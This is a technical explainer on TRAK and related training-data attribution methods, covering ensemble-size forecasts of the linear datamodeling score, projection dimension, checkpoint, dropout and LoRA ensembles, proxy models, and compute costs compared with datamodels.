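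Vary and colleagues tested the forecasts in three settings: CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9, QNLI with BERT, and WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text, with a fine-tuned GPT-2 language model of 124 million parameters. They trained 40 models on each of 300 subsets for CIFAR-10, and 20 models on each of 400 subsets for each of the other two settings. They based each forecast on half of the retraining seeds and compared it with an LDS measured on the other half, so that the same chance variation in retraining could not make the two agree. They also removed the estimated effect of that variation from both the forecast and the measured LDS. The tests covered TRAK, TracIn, and two other attribution methods, EK-FAC and SOURCE.

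Forecasts from two members came within 0.008 of the measured LDS on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, and within 0.005 on WikiText-2, at every ensemble size tested. The exception was TRAK with one model per member on CIFAR-10, where the scores varied so much that Vary and colleagues used five members instead of two. These results support the formula over the sizes tested, but the ceiling is an extrapolation and cannot be checked directly with any finite ensemble.

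### Groups of models as members

Vary and colleagues also treated each of their groups of 5, 10 or 20 models as a single member. The formula then matches TRAK better, because each member is a complete TRAK result whose finished score enters the average.

A larger group has a smaller noise ratio because averaging removes more of the noise. If c is 39 for one model, it should be around 8 for a group of five, 4 for a group of ten and 2 for a group of 20. Two groups of 20 would then correlate at about 0.34, compared with 0.025 for two single models, so one pair of groups gives a far more reliable estimate of c. But a forecast from two groups of 20 requires training 40 models instead of the five needed for a forecast from single models.

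Grouping can also change the limit that accuracy approaches as members are added. With one model per member, the ensemble approaches the limit of joint averaging, which includes the full covariance between kernel values and Q values. With 20 models per member, a twentieth of that covariance remains, so the limit is close to that of ordinary TRAK. The two limits may differ considerably, since joint averaging gave a clearly lower LDS than separate averaging on CIFAR-2. A forecast from single-model members therefore applies to an ensemble of jointly averaged models, and ordinary TRAK with the same number of models could reach a higher LDS.

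### Why the best k depends on M

The number of coordinates k also affects how much a user gains from more models. On CIFAR-2, Park and colleagues tested ensembles of 10, 20 and so on up to 100 models. For each size, the LDS rose and then fell as k increased, and the peak came at a higher k for larger ensembles. On CIFAR-10 with 100 models, the LDS was still rising between k = 1,000 and k = 4,000, from 0.308 to 0.355.

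Park and colleagues hypothesise that the LDS falls because a large k weakens the regularising effect of compression. After compression, TRAK in effect runs a linear regression with k inputs. The factor (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ divides by the amount of variation among the training gradients in each direction, so it magnifies small errors in directions with little variation. There are many such directions when k is close to the number of training examples. Statisticians know this effect from related methods that compress the inputs before a regression, but Park and colleagues did not test whether it causes the fall in TRAK's LDS.

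If the hypothesis is right, the growth formula shows why the best k should rise with M. Suppose, for illustration, that a small k gives a ceiling of 0.5 with c = 20, and a large k gives a ceiling of 0.6 with c = 40. With ten models, the small k reaches 0.29 and the large k only 0.27. With 100 models, they reach 0.46 and 0.51. The large k overtakes at about 25 models, because averaging removes its extra noise but cannot raise the small k's lower ceiling. A value of k tuned on a few models may therefore be too low for a large ensemble. An LDS curve measured at one fixed k also understates the gain from adding models if the user adjusts k along with M.

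*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss result, the usual mathematical argument for random projection, does not settle how large k should be. The result covers only inner products between gradients, but TRAK's scores also depend on the inverse of a matrix built from those gradients, and inverting that matrix can magnify small errors. The paper proves that, without explicit regularisation, compression preserves the scores exactly if k is at least the number of independent directions among the training gradients. With a smaller k, no guarantee of relative accuracy can hold for all pairs of gradients. In a large network the number of independent directions is typically close to the number of training examples, which is 10,000 for CIFAR-2 and 50,000 for CIFAR-10. TRAK used 4,000 and 20,000 coordinates in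 these settings, so its scores are not guaranteed to be close to those from uncompressed gradients. However, the LDS on CIFAR-2 falls at high k, so matching the uncompressed scores closely may not be desirable.

The requirement is much weaker with ridge regularisation, which adds a constant r to every diagonal entry of the matrix before inverting it. What counts then is the effective dimension,

Σ sᵢ / (sᵢ + r) over all directions i

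where sᵢ is the amount of variation in direction i. A direction with far more variation than r counts as nearly one, and a direction with far less counts as nearly zero. With r = 1, for example, 100 directions with sᵢ = 10 and 9,900 directions with sᵢ = 0.01 have an effective dimension of about 189, although there are 10,000 directions in all. The k needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the effective dimension and to the inverse square of the tolerated error.

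Hu and colleagues also identify an error that arises when part of the test example's gradient lies outside the span of the training gradients. Without compression, this part has no effect on the scores, but random projection mixes some of it into them. Their bound on this error shrinks with the square root of k. TRAK draws a new projection for every model, so averaging over models should reduce such errors too, and a larger M can partly make up for a smaller k.

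These theorems describe how closely compressed scores match uncompressed ones. They do not predict the LDS, so they cannot by themselves explain why it falls at high k. For an explanation, Hu and colleagues cite *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025), whose experiments trace the fall to an interaction between k and the strength of explicit regularisation. TRAK's original formula has no ridge term, so any regularisation would have to come from the choice of k.

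The results in *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) are consistent with the regularisation hypothesis. *SurrogateSHAP* used TRAK with an explicit regularisation term on image generators. The LDS was much the same for k = 4,096 and k = 32,768 but depended heavily on the strength of the regularisation. However, the task was to credit the contributors of training images for overall properties of the generated images, such as diversity, which differs from the CIFAR-2 task. A more direct test would be to estimate c and the ceiling at several values of k on CIFAR-2. If the hypothesis is right, c should rise steeply with k in the range where the LDS falls.

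## Using several checkpoints, or early ones, from the same training run

The models that TRAK averages need not all come from separate, complete training runs. A user can save a model's parameters at any point during a run as a checkpoint. To reduce training, the user can take several checkpoints from each run, which gives the same M with fewer runs, or keep M separate runs but stop each one early. Park and colleagues tried both on CIFAR-10, and taking several checkpoints per run saved far more training relative to the accuracy lost than stopping early did.

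### Several checkpoints from each run

Park and colleagues kept the total number of checkpoints at 100 and k at 4,000, and varied how many training runs the checkpoints came from. With 100 runs they used only the final checkpoint of each, with ten runs the last ten, and with five runs the last 20. The LDS was 0.355 with 100 runs, 0.350 with ten, 0.340 with six and 0.329 with five, which is 93% of the LDS with 100 runs.

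The experiment did not test the same five runs with one checkpoint each, so it doesn't directly show how much the extra checkpoints added, but the growth formula gives a rough estimate. If 100 independent models reach an LDS of 0.355, five should reach about 0.17 when the attribution noise ratio c is 20, and about 0.13 when c is 49. Park and colleagues did not measure c in this setting, but the value fitted to CIFAR-2, 39, falls between these two. On these assumptions, using 20 checkpoints per run instead of one raised the LDS by a factor of about two or more.

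The experiment also leaves out the option that needs the least compute, a single training run, and it includes no text models. Yet users of large language models may have the most to gain from using checkpoints. Park and colleagues point out that checkpoints would be valuable where even fine-tuning several models takes too much compute.

### How many independent models a run is worth

Checkpoints from one run share the same starting parameters, order of training examples and random training subset. Any error these cause in the scores tends to appear in all of the run's checkpoints, so averaging over the checkpoints can't remove it.

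Suppose that the predictions from each checkpoint have an error variance V, and that the errors of any two checkpoints from the same run have a correlation of r. The sum of T such errors contains T variances of size V and T(T − 1) covariances of size rV. Dividing by T² gives the variance of their average:

V × (1 + (T − 1)r) / T

Averaging over I separate runs divides this by I. Since M independent models would have an error variance of V/M, the checkpoints together count as

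I × T / (1 + (T − 1)r) independent models

If r is 0, every checkpoint counts as a separate model. If r is 1, extra checkpoints add nothing, so the effective number of models is I. For values in between, the effective number approaches I/r as T grows. With r = 0.1, for example, a single run with 20 checkpoints counts as about seven models, and adding more checkpoints can't raise that above ten.

Putting this number into the growth formula in place of M makes it possible to work backwards from the measured LDS. For five runs,

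(1 + c/equivalent number) / (1 + c/100) = (0.355 / 0.329)² ≈ 1.16

and the same calculation works for six and ten runs. The last two columns are estimates that do not appear in the original paper.

| Runs | Checkpoints per run | LDS | Equivalent independent models if c = 20 | If c = 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.329 | 50 | 67 |
| 6 | about 17 | 0.340 | 65 | 78 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.350 | 85 | 92 |
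| 100 | 1 | 0.355 | 100 | 100 |

Each of the five runs thus counts as 10 to 13 models, which corresponds to an r of 0.03 to 0.05. Even that may be too high, because the calculation assumes that all checkpoints are equally good apart from chance errors. A CIFAR-10 run lasts only 24 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), so twenty checkpoints from different epochs must include at least one from epoch 5 or earlier, when the model is far from fully trained. Some of the drop from 0.355 to 0.329 may come from such weaker checkpoints instead of from correlated errors.

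### A single run, and the part played by random projection

Deng and colleagues tested a single run on a much smaller problem. The setting appears to be a three-layer network trained on 5,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, because the LDS for one model matches their other results in that setting.

| Number averaged | Checkpoints of one run | Independent models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
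| 3 | 0.170 | 0.217 |
| 5 | 0.188 | 0.275 |

The LDS for independent models grows roughly as the square root of their number, so c must be much larger than 5, and the gain from T checkpoints should be close to √(T / (1 + (T − 1)r)). Solving for r gives about 0.27 with three checkpoints and 0.28 with five. At that correlation, checkpoints from a single run can never raise the LDS more than about four independent models would, however many the user saves.

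Much of the gain may come from the new random projection used with each checkpoint, rather than from the checkpoints themselves. In a separate experiment, Deng and colleagues processed one final MNIST model repeatedly, with a new projection each time. The LDS rose from 0.122 to 0.210 with ten projections and 0.217 with 25. These results give an r of 0.26 and 0.29, about the same as for the checkpoints. By the formula, five projections of the final model would have reached an LDS of about 0.19, and five checkpoints reached 0.188, so the changes in the network between checkpoints seem to have contributed little here.

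The correlation on CIFAR-10 must have been much lower. With r = 0.27, the five runs of 20 checkpoints each would have been equivalent to only 16 independent models and reached an LDS between 0.22 and 0.26, well below the measured 0.329. One possible reason is tighter compression on CIFAR-10, where TRAK used 4,000 coordinates for 50,000 training examples, compared with about 2,000 for 5,000 examples on MNIST. If compression causes a larger share of the noise on CIFAR-10, new projections remove more of the noise there. Larger differences between the checkpoints could also lower the correlation. Processing the final checkpoint of each of the five runs with 20 projections would help separate the two explanations without further training.

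A user can estimate r from the same pairwise differences used to estimate c, without retraining any models for evaluation. The differences between two checkpoints from different runs give an estimate of V. If both checkpoints come from the same run, the errors they share also cancel, so the same calculation estimates V(1 − r). If the second estimate is 70% of the first, r is about 0.3. This requires at least two runs, and the checkpoints should be of similar quality.

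The cancellation also means that a user should not treat checkpoints of one run as separate ensemble members when estimating c by the method of Vary and colleagues. The shared errors would look like part of the true signal, and the estimate would come out as

c(1 − r) / (1 + cr)

With c = 39 and r = 0.05, this is about 13, so the user would greatly underestimate the benefit of additional runs. Vary and colleagues avoid this by using one model per run for TRAK. For methods that need several checkpoints per run, they first combine each run's checkpoints and then count the run as one ensemble member.

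Using few runs also means few training subsets. If each of five runs trains on a random half of CIFAR-10, about one image in 32, or roughly 1,600 images, is in none of the five subsets. It also becomes difficult to cross-validate the cut-off for soft-thresholding, because 100 checkpoints from five runs still provide only five subsets.

### Stopping runs early

To test early checkpoints, Park and colleagues took one checkpoint from each of 100 independent runs, at epoch 1, 5, 10, 15 or 25. (They give the full length as 25 epochs here but 24 in their description of the set-up.) With k = 1,000, the LDS was 0.100 after one epoch, 0.204 after five, 0.265 after ten, 0.293 after 15 and 0.308 at the end of training. Even with first-epoch checkpoints, TRAK was more accurate than TracIn, which reached 0.056 on CIFAR-10 with 20 models.

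Most of the improvement comes in the first ten epochs, probably because a network's features, the input patterns it responds to, change rapidly at first and then settle. Park and colleagues cite earlier research that describes training in these two stages, and they say TRAK models only the second. After one epoch, TRAK's linear approximation is poor because the network will still change a lot before it becomes the finished model whose outputs the LDS uses.

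All runs share such an error, so adding more runs would not remove it. Noise alone is unlikely to explain the low score. If c is 39 for finished models, the growth formula implies that noise alone could lower the LDS to 0.100 only if c were about 1,200 after one epoch. The early checkpoints probably have a lower ceiling.

The Q values may also contribute. After one epoch, a model's predictions are still uncertain for many examples that it will later fit with confidence, so Q is less useful for identifying the examples that matter at the end of training. The experiment changed the gradients and Q together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A user could test this by combining gradients from early checkpoints with Q values from a few finished models.

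The two experiments used different values of k, so the next table gives each LDS as a share of the LDS for 100 complete runs in the same experiment.

| Method | Training, as a share of 100 complete runs | Share of the LDS kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 runs, 20 checkpoints each | 5% | 93% |
| 6 runs, about 17 checkpoints each | 6% | 96% |
| 10 runs, 10 checkpoints each | 10% | 99% |
| 100 runs, stopped after 1 epoch | 4% | 32% |
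| 100 runs, stopped after 5 epochs | 20% | 66% |
| 100 runs, stopped after 10 epochs | 40% | 86% |
| 100 runs, stopped after 15 epochs | 60% | 95% |

Five complete runs take about as much training as 100 one-epoch runs but keep almost three times as much of the LDS.

Stopping early is not clearly better than training fewer models to completion. One hundred runs of 15 epochs take as much training as 60 complete runs, for which the growth formula predicts an LDS of about 0.29 if c is 20 and 0.28 if c is 49. The measured LDS for the 100 shorter runs is only slightly higher, at 0.293, and the user has to compute gradients for 100 models instead of 60. Early stopping should have a larger advantage in small ensembles, where each additional model removes more noise.

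The experiments provide little evidence about fine-tuned language models. These models start with features learned in pretraining, so their features may change less during fine-tuning. Using an early checkpoint may therefore reduce TRAK's accuracy less, but successive checkpoints may also be more alike, so using several from each run may help less.

### Late or spread-out checkpoints

Late checkpoints give the best scores individually but tend to resemble each other. How much they differ depends partly on the learning rate, which scales the size of each training step. Vary and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 set-up in which the learning rate rises from zero to 0.5 over the first five epochs, then falls linearly to zero at epoch 24. The last five epochs make up a fifth of the run but only about 5% of the learning rate summed over all steps. The parameters probably move little in that time,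 so the last few checkpoints may differ mainly in their random projections.

Checkpoints further apart in training differ more, but the earlier ones come from a less trained model. For CIFAR-10, the results for 15 and 25 epochs suggest spreading the checkpoints over roughly the last 40% of the run as a compromise. Every checkpoint in that range should give at least about 95% of the final LDS when averaged over many runs. The condition with ten runs came close to this range, since the last ten checkpoints of a 24-epoch run start at epoch 15 if the user saves one per epoch. Its LDS was only 0.005 lower than with 100 runs. However, Park and colleagues changed the number of runs and the range of epochs at the same time, so their results don't show which range is best for a fixed number of runs.

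The same range may not suit other training procedures. When Vary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText-2, they kept the learning rate constant for all three epochs. This keeps the parameters changing until the end of training, so late checkpoints may differ more than they do on CIFAR-10.

The learning-rate schedule also matters for early stopping. At epoch 15 of the CIFAR-10 schedule, the learning rate is still almost half its maximum, and the parameters fluctuate more than they will at the end. Park and colleagues describe their models as checkpoints from early epochs, so they probably kept the schedule of the complete run. A user who plans to train for only 15 epochs could let the learning rate fall to zero by then. The resulting models might be more like fully trained ones and give a higher LDS than 0.293.

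### How TracIn and SOURCE use checkpoints

TRAK uses each checkpoint to estimate the same scores and weights all checkpoints equally, regardless of their order. TracIn and SOURCE instead use checkpoints to reconstruct how each training example affected the model during training.

TracIn adds up the immediate effects of an example. Write L for the training loss and η for the learning rate. A training step on example i changes the parameters by −η∇L(zᵢ), which lowers the loss on a test example z by approximately η times the inner product of the two gradients. Summing over the saved checkpoints θₜ gives the TracIn score:

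τ(z)ᵢ = Σ ηₜ ∇L(z; θₜ) · ∇L(zᵢ; θₜ)

In TracIn, each checkpoint represents the part of the run around it and is weighted by the learning rate. With the CIFAR-10 schedule, a checkpoint at epoch 5 has 19 times the weight of one at epoch 23, apart from differences in gradient size. In TRAK, checkpoints from epoch 5 gave only two thirds of the final LDS. The same checkpoint can have such different value in the two methods because TracIn estimates how much the model learned at that point, while TRAK uses the checkpoint as a substitute for the finished model. Park and colleagues found that adding more checkpoints from a run improved TracIn little, although averaging over several runs helped.

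TracIn ignores what happens to an effect after the step that caused it, and later training can erase it. SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, introduced, takes this into account. Removing an example changes the parameters slightly at each step that would have used it. Every later step then shrinks or preserves that change, depending on the curvature σ of the loss, which measures how quickly the gradient changes along a given direction. One step multiplies the change by about 1 − ησ, so the share that survives K steps is roughly

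exp(−ηKσ)

With η = 0.1 and K = 100, only 5% of a change remains in a direction with curvature 0.3, compared with 99% in a direction with curvature 0.001.

Following every training step exactly would require storing the parameters at each one, so Bae and colleagues divide the run into a few segments and treat the average gradient and curvature as constant within each.

1. Group the saved checkpoints by segment and average their gradients and curvature.
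2. For each segment, estimate the parameter change that removing the training example would cause there. In a direction with curvature σ, this is proportional to the average gradient times (1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ.
3. Multiply this change by the share that survives each later segment.
4. Add up the results over all segments, and use the test example's gradient at the final parameters to convert the total into a change in output.

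The order of the segments matters because later training can undo an early effect. In their main experiments, Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints for SOURCE, divided among an early, a middle and a late segment. They used only the final checkpoint of each run for TRAK, so their comparison does not show how well TRAK would perform with all six.

Within a segment, SOURCE also treats checkpoints as interchangeable, but it averages their gradients and curvature before computing scores. Averaging Gram matrices before scoring worked badly for TRAK, but those matrices came from independently trained models. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run are much more alike, so averaging before scoring may do less harm in SOURCE.

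Following the path of training is especially useful when training has several stages. Suppose a model trains on one dataset and then another, and a user wants to know how an example from the first dataset affected the final model. SOURCE can calculate the example's effect in the first stage and then estimate how much of it remained after the second. TRAK cannot separate the stages, so Bae and colleagues had to apply it to both datasets as if they were one. Averaging over more checkpoints would make those scores less noisy, but they still wouldn't account for the order in which the model was trained on the data.

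## Dropout masks, low-rank fine-tuning and smaller models as cheaper substitutes

Deng and colleagues proposed two alternatives to checkpoints for getting more models out of fewer training runs. Both create variants of a trained model, either by switching off some of its units at random or by fine-tuning small add-ons to it. Another option is to keep the training runs independent but train much smaller networks.

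### Dropout ensembles

Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal units to zero at each training step, to keep the network from relying on any one of them. Users normally turn it off after training, but in a dropout ensemble they leave it on while computing TRAK scores. Each random selection, called a mask, turns the same stored parameters into a slightly different network with its own outputs and gradients. Deng and colleagues dropped one unit in ten.

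The user trains I models independently and applies D masks to each. TRAK then averages over all the masked variants:

τ(z) = [average of φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ over all I × D variants] × [average of Q over all I × D variants]

M is therefore I × D, while training time and storage depend only on I. Every variant needs its own gradients, so the masks do not reduce the work of scoring. Five runs with ten masks each require 50 rounds of scoring, twice as many as 25 independent models would need.

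To shorten the scoring, Deng and colleagues also tried a forward-only version, which uses the masks for Q alone:

τ(z) = [average of φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ over the I original models] × [average of Q over all I × D variants]

Q depends only on the network's outputs, so computing it requires only a forward pass. Gradients also require a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. With five runs, the forward-only version reached about the same LDS as the full version in roughly half the scoring time.

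Deng and colleagues compared dropout ensembles with independent models in four settings. Five runs with masks reached a higher LDS than 25 independent models, with 80% less training, in three of them: a three-layer network on MNIST, a three-layer network on CIFAR-2, and a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2. In the fourth, a single run with masks did better than ten independent models of the Music Transformer, which composes piano music one event at a time, such as pressing or releasing a key.

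### How much the masks contribute

As with checkpoints, part of the gain from dropout masks comes from using a new random projection for each variant. The table compares dropout masks against new projections alone on MNIST, for one, three and five runs.

| Variants per run | LDS, 1 run | LDS, 3 runs | LDS, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no mask | 0.122 | 0.217 | 0.275 |
| 10 projections, no masks | 0.210 | 0.335 | 0.398 |
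| 10 masks | 0.249 | 0.399 | 0.457 |
| 25 projections, no masks | 0.217 | 0.351 | 0.413 |
| 25 masks | 0.316 | 0.458 | 0.502 |

New projections alone give about two thirds of the improvement from ten dropout masks, and between half and three fifths of the improvement from 25. Adding more than ten projections gives almost no further benefit, whereas adding masks still helps at 25, though by smaller and smaller amounts. With five runs, the first ten masks raise the LDS by 0.182 and the next 15 by only 0.045.

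Beyond ten masks, adding another training run raises the LDS more than adding masks. Three runs with ten masks each need 30 rounds of scoring and reach an LDS of 0.399, while one run with 25 masks needs 25 rounds and reaches 0.316. Masks, like checkpoints, cannot remove the errors that all variants of a run share. Applying 25 masks to each of five checkpoints from one run gave 125 variants and an LDS of 0.373, while five runs with ten masks each gave 50 variants and an LDS of 0.457.

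Other attribution methods provide cleaner evidence that the masks themselves help. Deng and colleagues tested influence functions and Grad-Dot (a plain inner product of gradients) on MNIST without random projection. With either method, one model with masks matched ten independent models.

The success of the forward-only version is harder to explain. Its formula includes only one set of kernel values per run, so it should lose the benefit of repeated projection. The software may still project the shared gradients anew for each mask. That would help explain why, with five MNIST runs, peak memory rose by almost 190 MB per additional mask, although the extra Q values would fill only about 0.1 MB. Masks may also make Q more informative. Most Q values are probably close to zero after 100 epochs, and switching off some units would lower the network's confidence by different amounts for different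 examples.

### LoRA ensembles

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a technique for fine-tuning a large model by training only a small number of additional parameters. Neural networks store most of their parameters in matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

W + BA

Deng and colleagues adapted two matrices in each of the Music Transformer's six layers. Each matrix is 512 by 512, so it has 262,144 entries. For each matrix, they gave B eight columns and A eight rows, so the two together have only 8,192 entries to train. A full set of these additions, called an adapter, has about 0.1 million parameters, compared with 13.1 million in the model.

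A LoRA ensemble for the Music Transformer takes four steps.

1. Train one or more base models on the full training set for ten epochs, half as many as for an ordinary independent model.
2. Draw several random halves of the training set for each base model.
3. For each half, attach a new adapter to the base model and train it for another ten epochs on that half.
4. Treat every combination of base model and adapter as one model in TRAK's average.

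One base model with three adapters reached about the same LDS as five independent models, with 78.4% less training time, 60.5% less scoring time and 79.6% fewer stored parameters. Training the base model and all three adapters took slightly longer than training one independent model. Scoring with an adapter took about two thirds as long as scoring with a full model, presumably because TRAK needs gradients only for the adapter's parameters.

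These savings make LoRA attractive when most of the computation goes to scoring, and dropout masks can add to that scoring computation. However, Deng and colleagues do not report how well the base model would do with three new projections and no adapters, so it is unclear how much the fine-tuning contributes.

Training on random halves also has a weaker effect here than in ordinary TRAK. The base model has already trained on every example, so an adapter trained without an example still builds on parameters that the example influenced. If the training set contains two copies of an image, no model in the ensemble was trained with both left out.

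### How far these results might carry over

These experiments used tasks with 5,000 training examples each and networks with 0.11 to 13.1 million parameters. Each gradient was compressed to 2,048 coordinates, which is fairly mild relative to the size of the training set. On larger datasets, projection noise may account for a different share of the total noise, which would change how much masks or adapters help. The LDS measurements used 50 training subsets, half as many as Park and colleagues did, so small differences between methods are uncertain.

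A user who forecasts accuracy with Vary and colleagues' method should count all variants of a run as one ensemble member, as with checkpoints.

Deng and colleagues published their results in 2024, and replications by other groups are hard to find. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping team, did not test the substitutes further. It used ordinary TRAK ensembles of ten models for the Music Transformer and ResNet-9, and of five for GPT-2. The evidence for the large savings therefore comes mainly from the original experiments.

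### Smaller models

A proxy model is a small network used in place of a larger one. Separately trained proxies have independent errors, so averaging over them reduces those errors as usual. However, training examples may affect the small network differently from the large one.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* first tested this without attribution scores. It trained language models of different sizes on each of ten datasets, including encyclopedia articles, books and text chosen by selection algorithms, and compared their losses on six test sets. Ranking the datasets by loss generally gave a similar order for models with 57 million parameters and models with 760 million, though the smaller models took 175 times less compute to train. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, the losses of small models were informative about those of large models even though the small models' answers were no better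 than random guesses. For models with about 40 million parameters, which used 370 times less compute, the agreement weakened only on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests.

Ten datasets from such different sources are easier to rank than random halves of a single dataset, so the LDS is a harder test. *Small-to-Large Generalization* measured the LDS for ResNet-18 image classifiers of different widths. For each width, it trained eight models and gave TRAK the checkpoints from about the last ten epochs of each run. It then compared the predictions with the results of retraining the widest network. On ImageNet, the LDS stayed between 0.19 and 0.21 for networks ranging from 181 million to 0.24 million parameters. On CIFAR-10, the LDS dropped sharply only for proxies more than 1,000 times smaller than the largest network.

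A small loss of this kind can be worth accepting because the same computation produces more proxies. Suppose that networks a tenth of the size take a tenth of the computation to train and score, so 30 of them take as much as three large ones. If the attribution noise ratio c is 39 for both sizes, three models reach 27% of their ceiling and 30 models reach 66%. The proxies would then give a higher LDS as long as their ceiling was more than about 40% of the large networks' ceiling. However, c may differ between sizes.

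*Small-to-Large Generalization* used ensembles of three language models and set k to 15,360. It used the scores to select training data for a 760-million-parameter model, but did not measure the LDS. Proxies with 125, 350 and 760 million parameters all led to better results than random selection, and the benefit began to shrink only when the proxy's training compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's.

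Three models may be enough for selecting data but too few for explaining a single prediction. The selection method averages each training example's scores over 2,577 target examples in one test and 23,107 in the other, which removes some of the noise that would remain in the scores for a single prediction.

### Choosing the proxy's architecture

Zhang and colleagues tested proxies that differ from the target model in design as well as size. They computed TRAK scores on each proxy and measured the LDS against retrainings of the target model. The table shows some of their results.

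| Target model | Proxy | Parameters relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2 | same design as target | 1 | 0.324 |
| | narrower ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.284 |
| | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 |
| | deeper ResNet-9 | 2.3 | 0.277 |
| | ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 0.099 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | same design as target | 1 | 0.458 |
| | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.448 |
| | 9 layers | 1.5 | 0.287 |
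| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | same design as target | 1 | 0.169 |
| | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 |
| | small GPT-2 pretrained on simple stories | 0.03 | 0.104 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that matching the architecture matters more than matching the size. For example, the deeper ResNet-9 and the ResNet-18 have almost the same number of parameters but very different scores. The good results in *Small-to-Large Generalization* fit this conclusion, since its image classifiers differed only in width.

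The evidence is less clear for proxies larger than the target. A nine-layer Music Transformer has the same basic design as the six-layer target, yet its LDS was far lower than that of the three-layer version. Zhang and colleagues did not check how well each proxy's scores predicted the results of retraining that proxy. The larger networks may produce noisier scores with ten models and k = 512, in which case a bigger ensemble would narrow the gap.

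They also tried distillation, which trains the proxy to imitate the target model's outputs. This made the outputs more similar but changed the LDS by at most about 0.03. TRAK computes its scores from gradients, which can differ between two networks even when their outputs are nearly the same.

Computing TRAK scores for a fine-tuned language model may not require training attribution models. Zhang and colleagues computed scores from GPT-2 before fine-tuning on WikiText-2 and tested them against retrained fine-tuned models. These scores had an LDS of 0.182, compared with 0.161 for scores from fine-tuned GPT-2. The difference is too small to show that skipping fine-tuning improves the scores, and the approach may work less well when fine-tuning changes a model more.

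## What TRAK costs compared with retraining thousands of models

For every model it uses, TRAK needs time to train the model and then to compute and compress a gradient for each training example. Datamodels need only training runs, but thousands of them. Park and colleagues therefore estimate the computing time as

TRAK: M × (training time + gradient time)

datamodels: number of models × training time

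The formulas omit smaller steps, such as inverting TRAK's matrix and fitting the datamodel's regression.

### The published comparison

Park and colleagues claim that TRAK is 100 to 1,000 times faster than comparably effective methods. The table gives their figures for the four test settings. All times are in minutes on one A100 graphics processor (GPU).

| Setting | TRAK models | TRAK minutes | TRAK LDS | Datamodel runs | Datamodel minutes | Datamodel LDS | Time ratio |
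|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5 | 3 | 0.203 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.162 | 167 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 20 | 0.271 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 | 125 |
| QNLI | 10 | 640 | 0.416 | 20,000 | 176,000 | 0.344 | 275 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.1445 | 180 |

On QNLI, TRAK takes under 11 hours and the datamodels take four months. Across the comparisons, TRAK is 125 to 275 times faster, which is near the lower end of the claimed range.

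Running times should be compared on the same type of GPU. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods for language models, the median job with 5,000 documents took 8.1 hours for SOURCE and 24.1 hours for a version of TracIn, although the two methods do the same work per checkpoint. Most of the large SOURCE jobs had run on newer GPUs. On a single type of GPU, the two methods took the same time per document.

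### Comparing at equal accuracy

TRAK has the higher LDS in every row of the table, so the ratios do not compare equally accurate results. Datamodels would need more runs to catch up. One can estimate how many by assuming that they follow the same kind of growth formula as TRAK, in which the LDS rises at most with the square root of the number of models. On CIFAR-10, matching TRAK's 0.271 would then take at least

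5,000 × (0.271 / 0.199)² ≈ 9,300 runs

or about 4,600 minutes, 230 times as long as TRAK. The same calculation gives ratios of about 260 for CIFAR-2, 300 for ImageNet and 400 for QNLI. These are rough figures, because the penalty in the datamodel regression could make the LDS grow faster or slower than the formula implies. They do suggest that the published ratios understate TRAK's advantage at this level of accuracy.

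TRAK's speed advantage over datamodels shrinks at higher accuracy. On CIFAR-2, 100 TRAK models reach an LDS of 0.516 and would take about 60 minutes. By the square-root estimate, datamodels would need at least 10,000 runs to match that, or about 5,100 minutes. That is 85 times as long, compared with 260 times at an LDS of 0.203. The earlier fit put TRAK's maximum LDS on CIFAR-2 at about 0.61, so only datamodels could reach a higher target.

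Park and colleagues acknowledge that datamodels can outperform TRAK when given more computation. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues found that the error of datamodel predictions kept falling as they used more of their 300,000 models, though they measured squared error rather than the LDS. At half a minute per model, training all 300,000 would take 104 days on one A100, while 100 TRAK models would take less than two hours.

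TRAK's lower accuracy may not matter much for some uses. Park and colleagues replaced datamodels with TRAK scores in two existing applications and report needing about a hundred times less computation. The first application estimates how few training images must be removed to make a model misclassify a test image. For this, they used 100 models with TRAK, compared with 50,000 with datamodels. Based on the times in the CIFAR-10 comparison, that would take 100 minutes instead of 25,000. The second application, ModelDiff, compares two training procedures by looking at which training examples each one relies on.

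### How much of the time goes to gradients

The number of models is a poor measure of TRAK's computing time. On QNLI, TRAK uses 2,000 times fewer models than datamodels do but only 275 times less computing time, because TRAK also runs a gradient pass over every training example for each model.

The published totals let us calculate how long this pass takes. Datamodels only require training, so 176,000 minutes for 20,000 QNLI models means 8.8 minutes of training per model. TRAK took 64 minutes per model, which leaves 55.2 minutes for the gradients. The other rows give the following estimates, which do not appear in the original paper.

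| Setting | Training, minutes per model | Gradients, minutes per model | Gradients as a share of TRAK's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 17.5 | 11.7 | 40% |
| QNLI | 8.8 | 55.2 | 86% |

The CIFAR-2 figure is the least certain, because rounding the total of three minutes could change the gradient time a lot.

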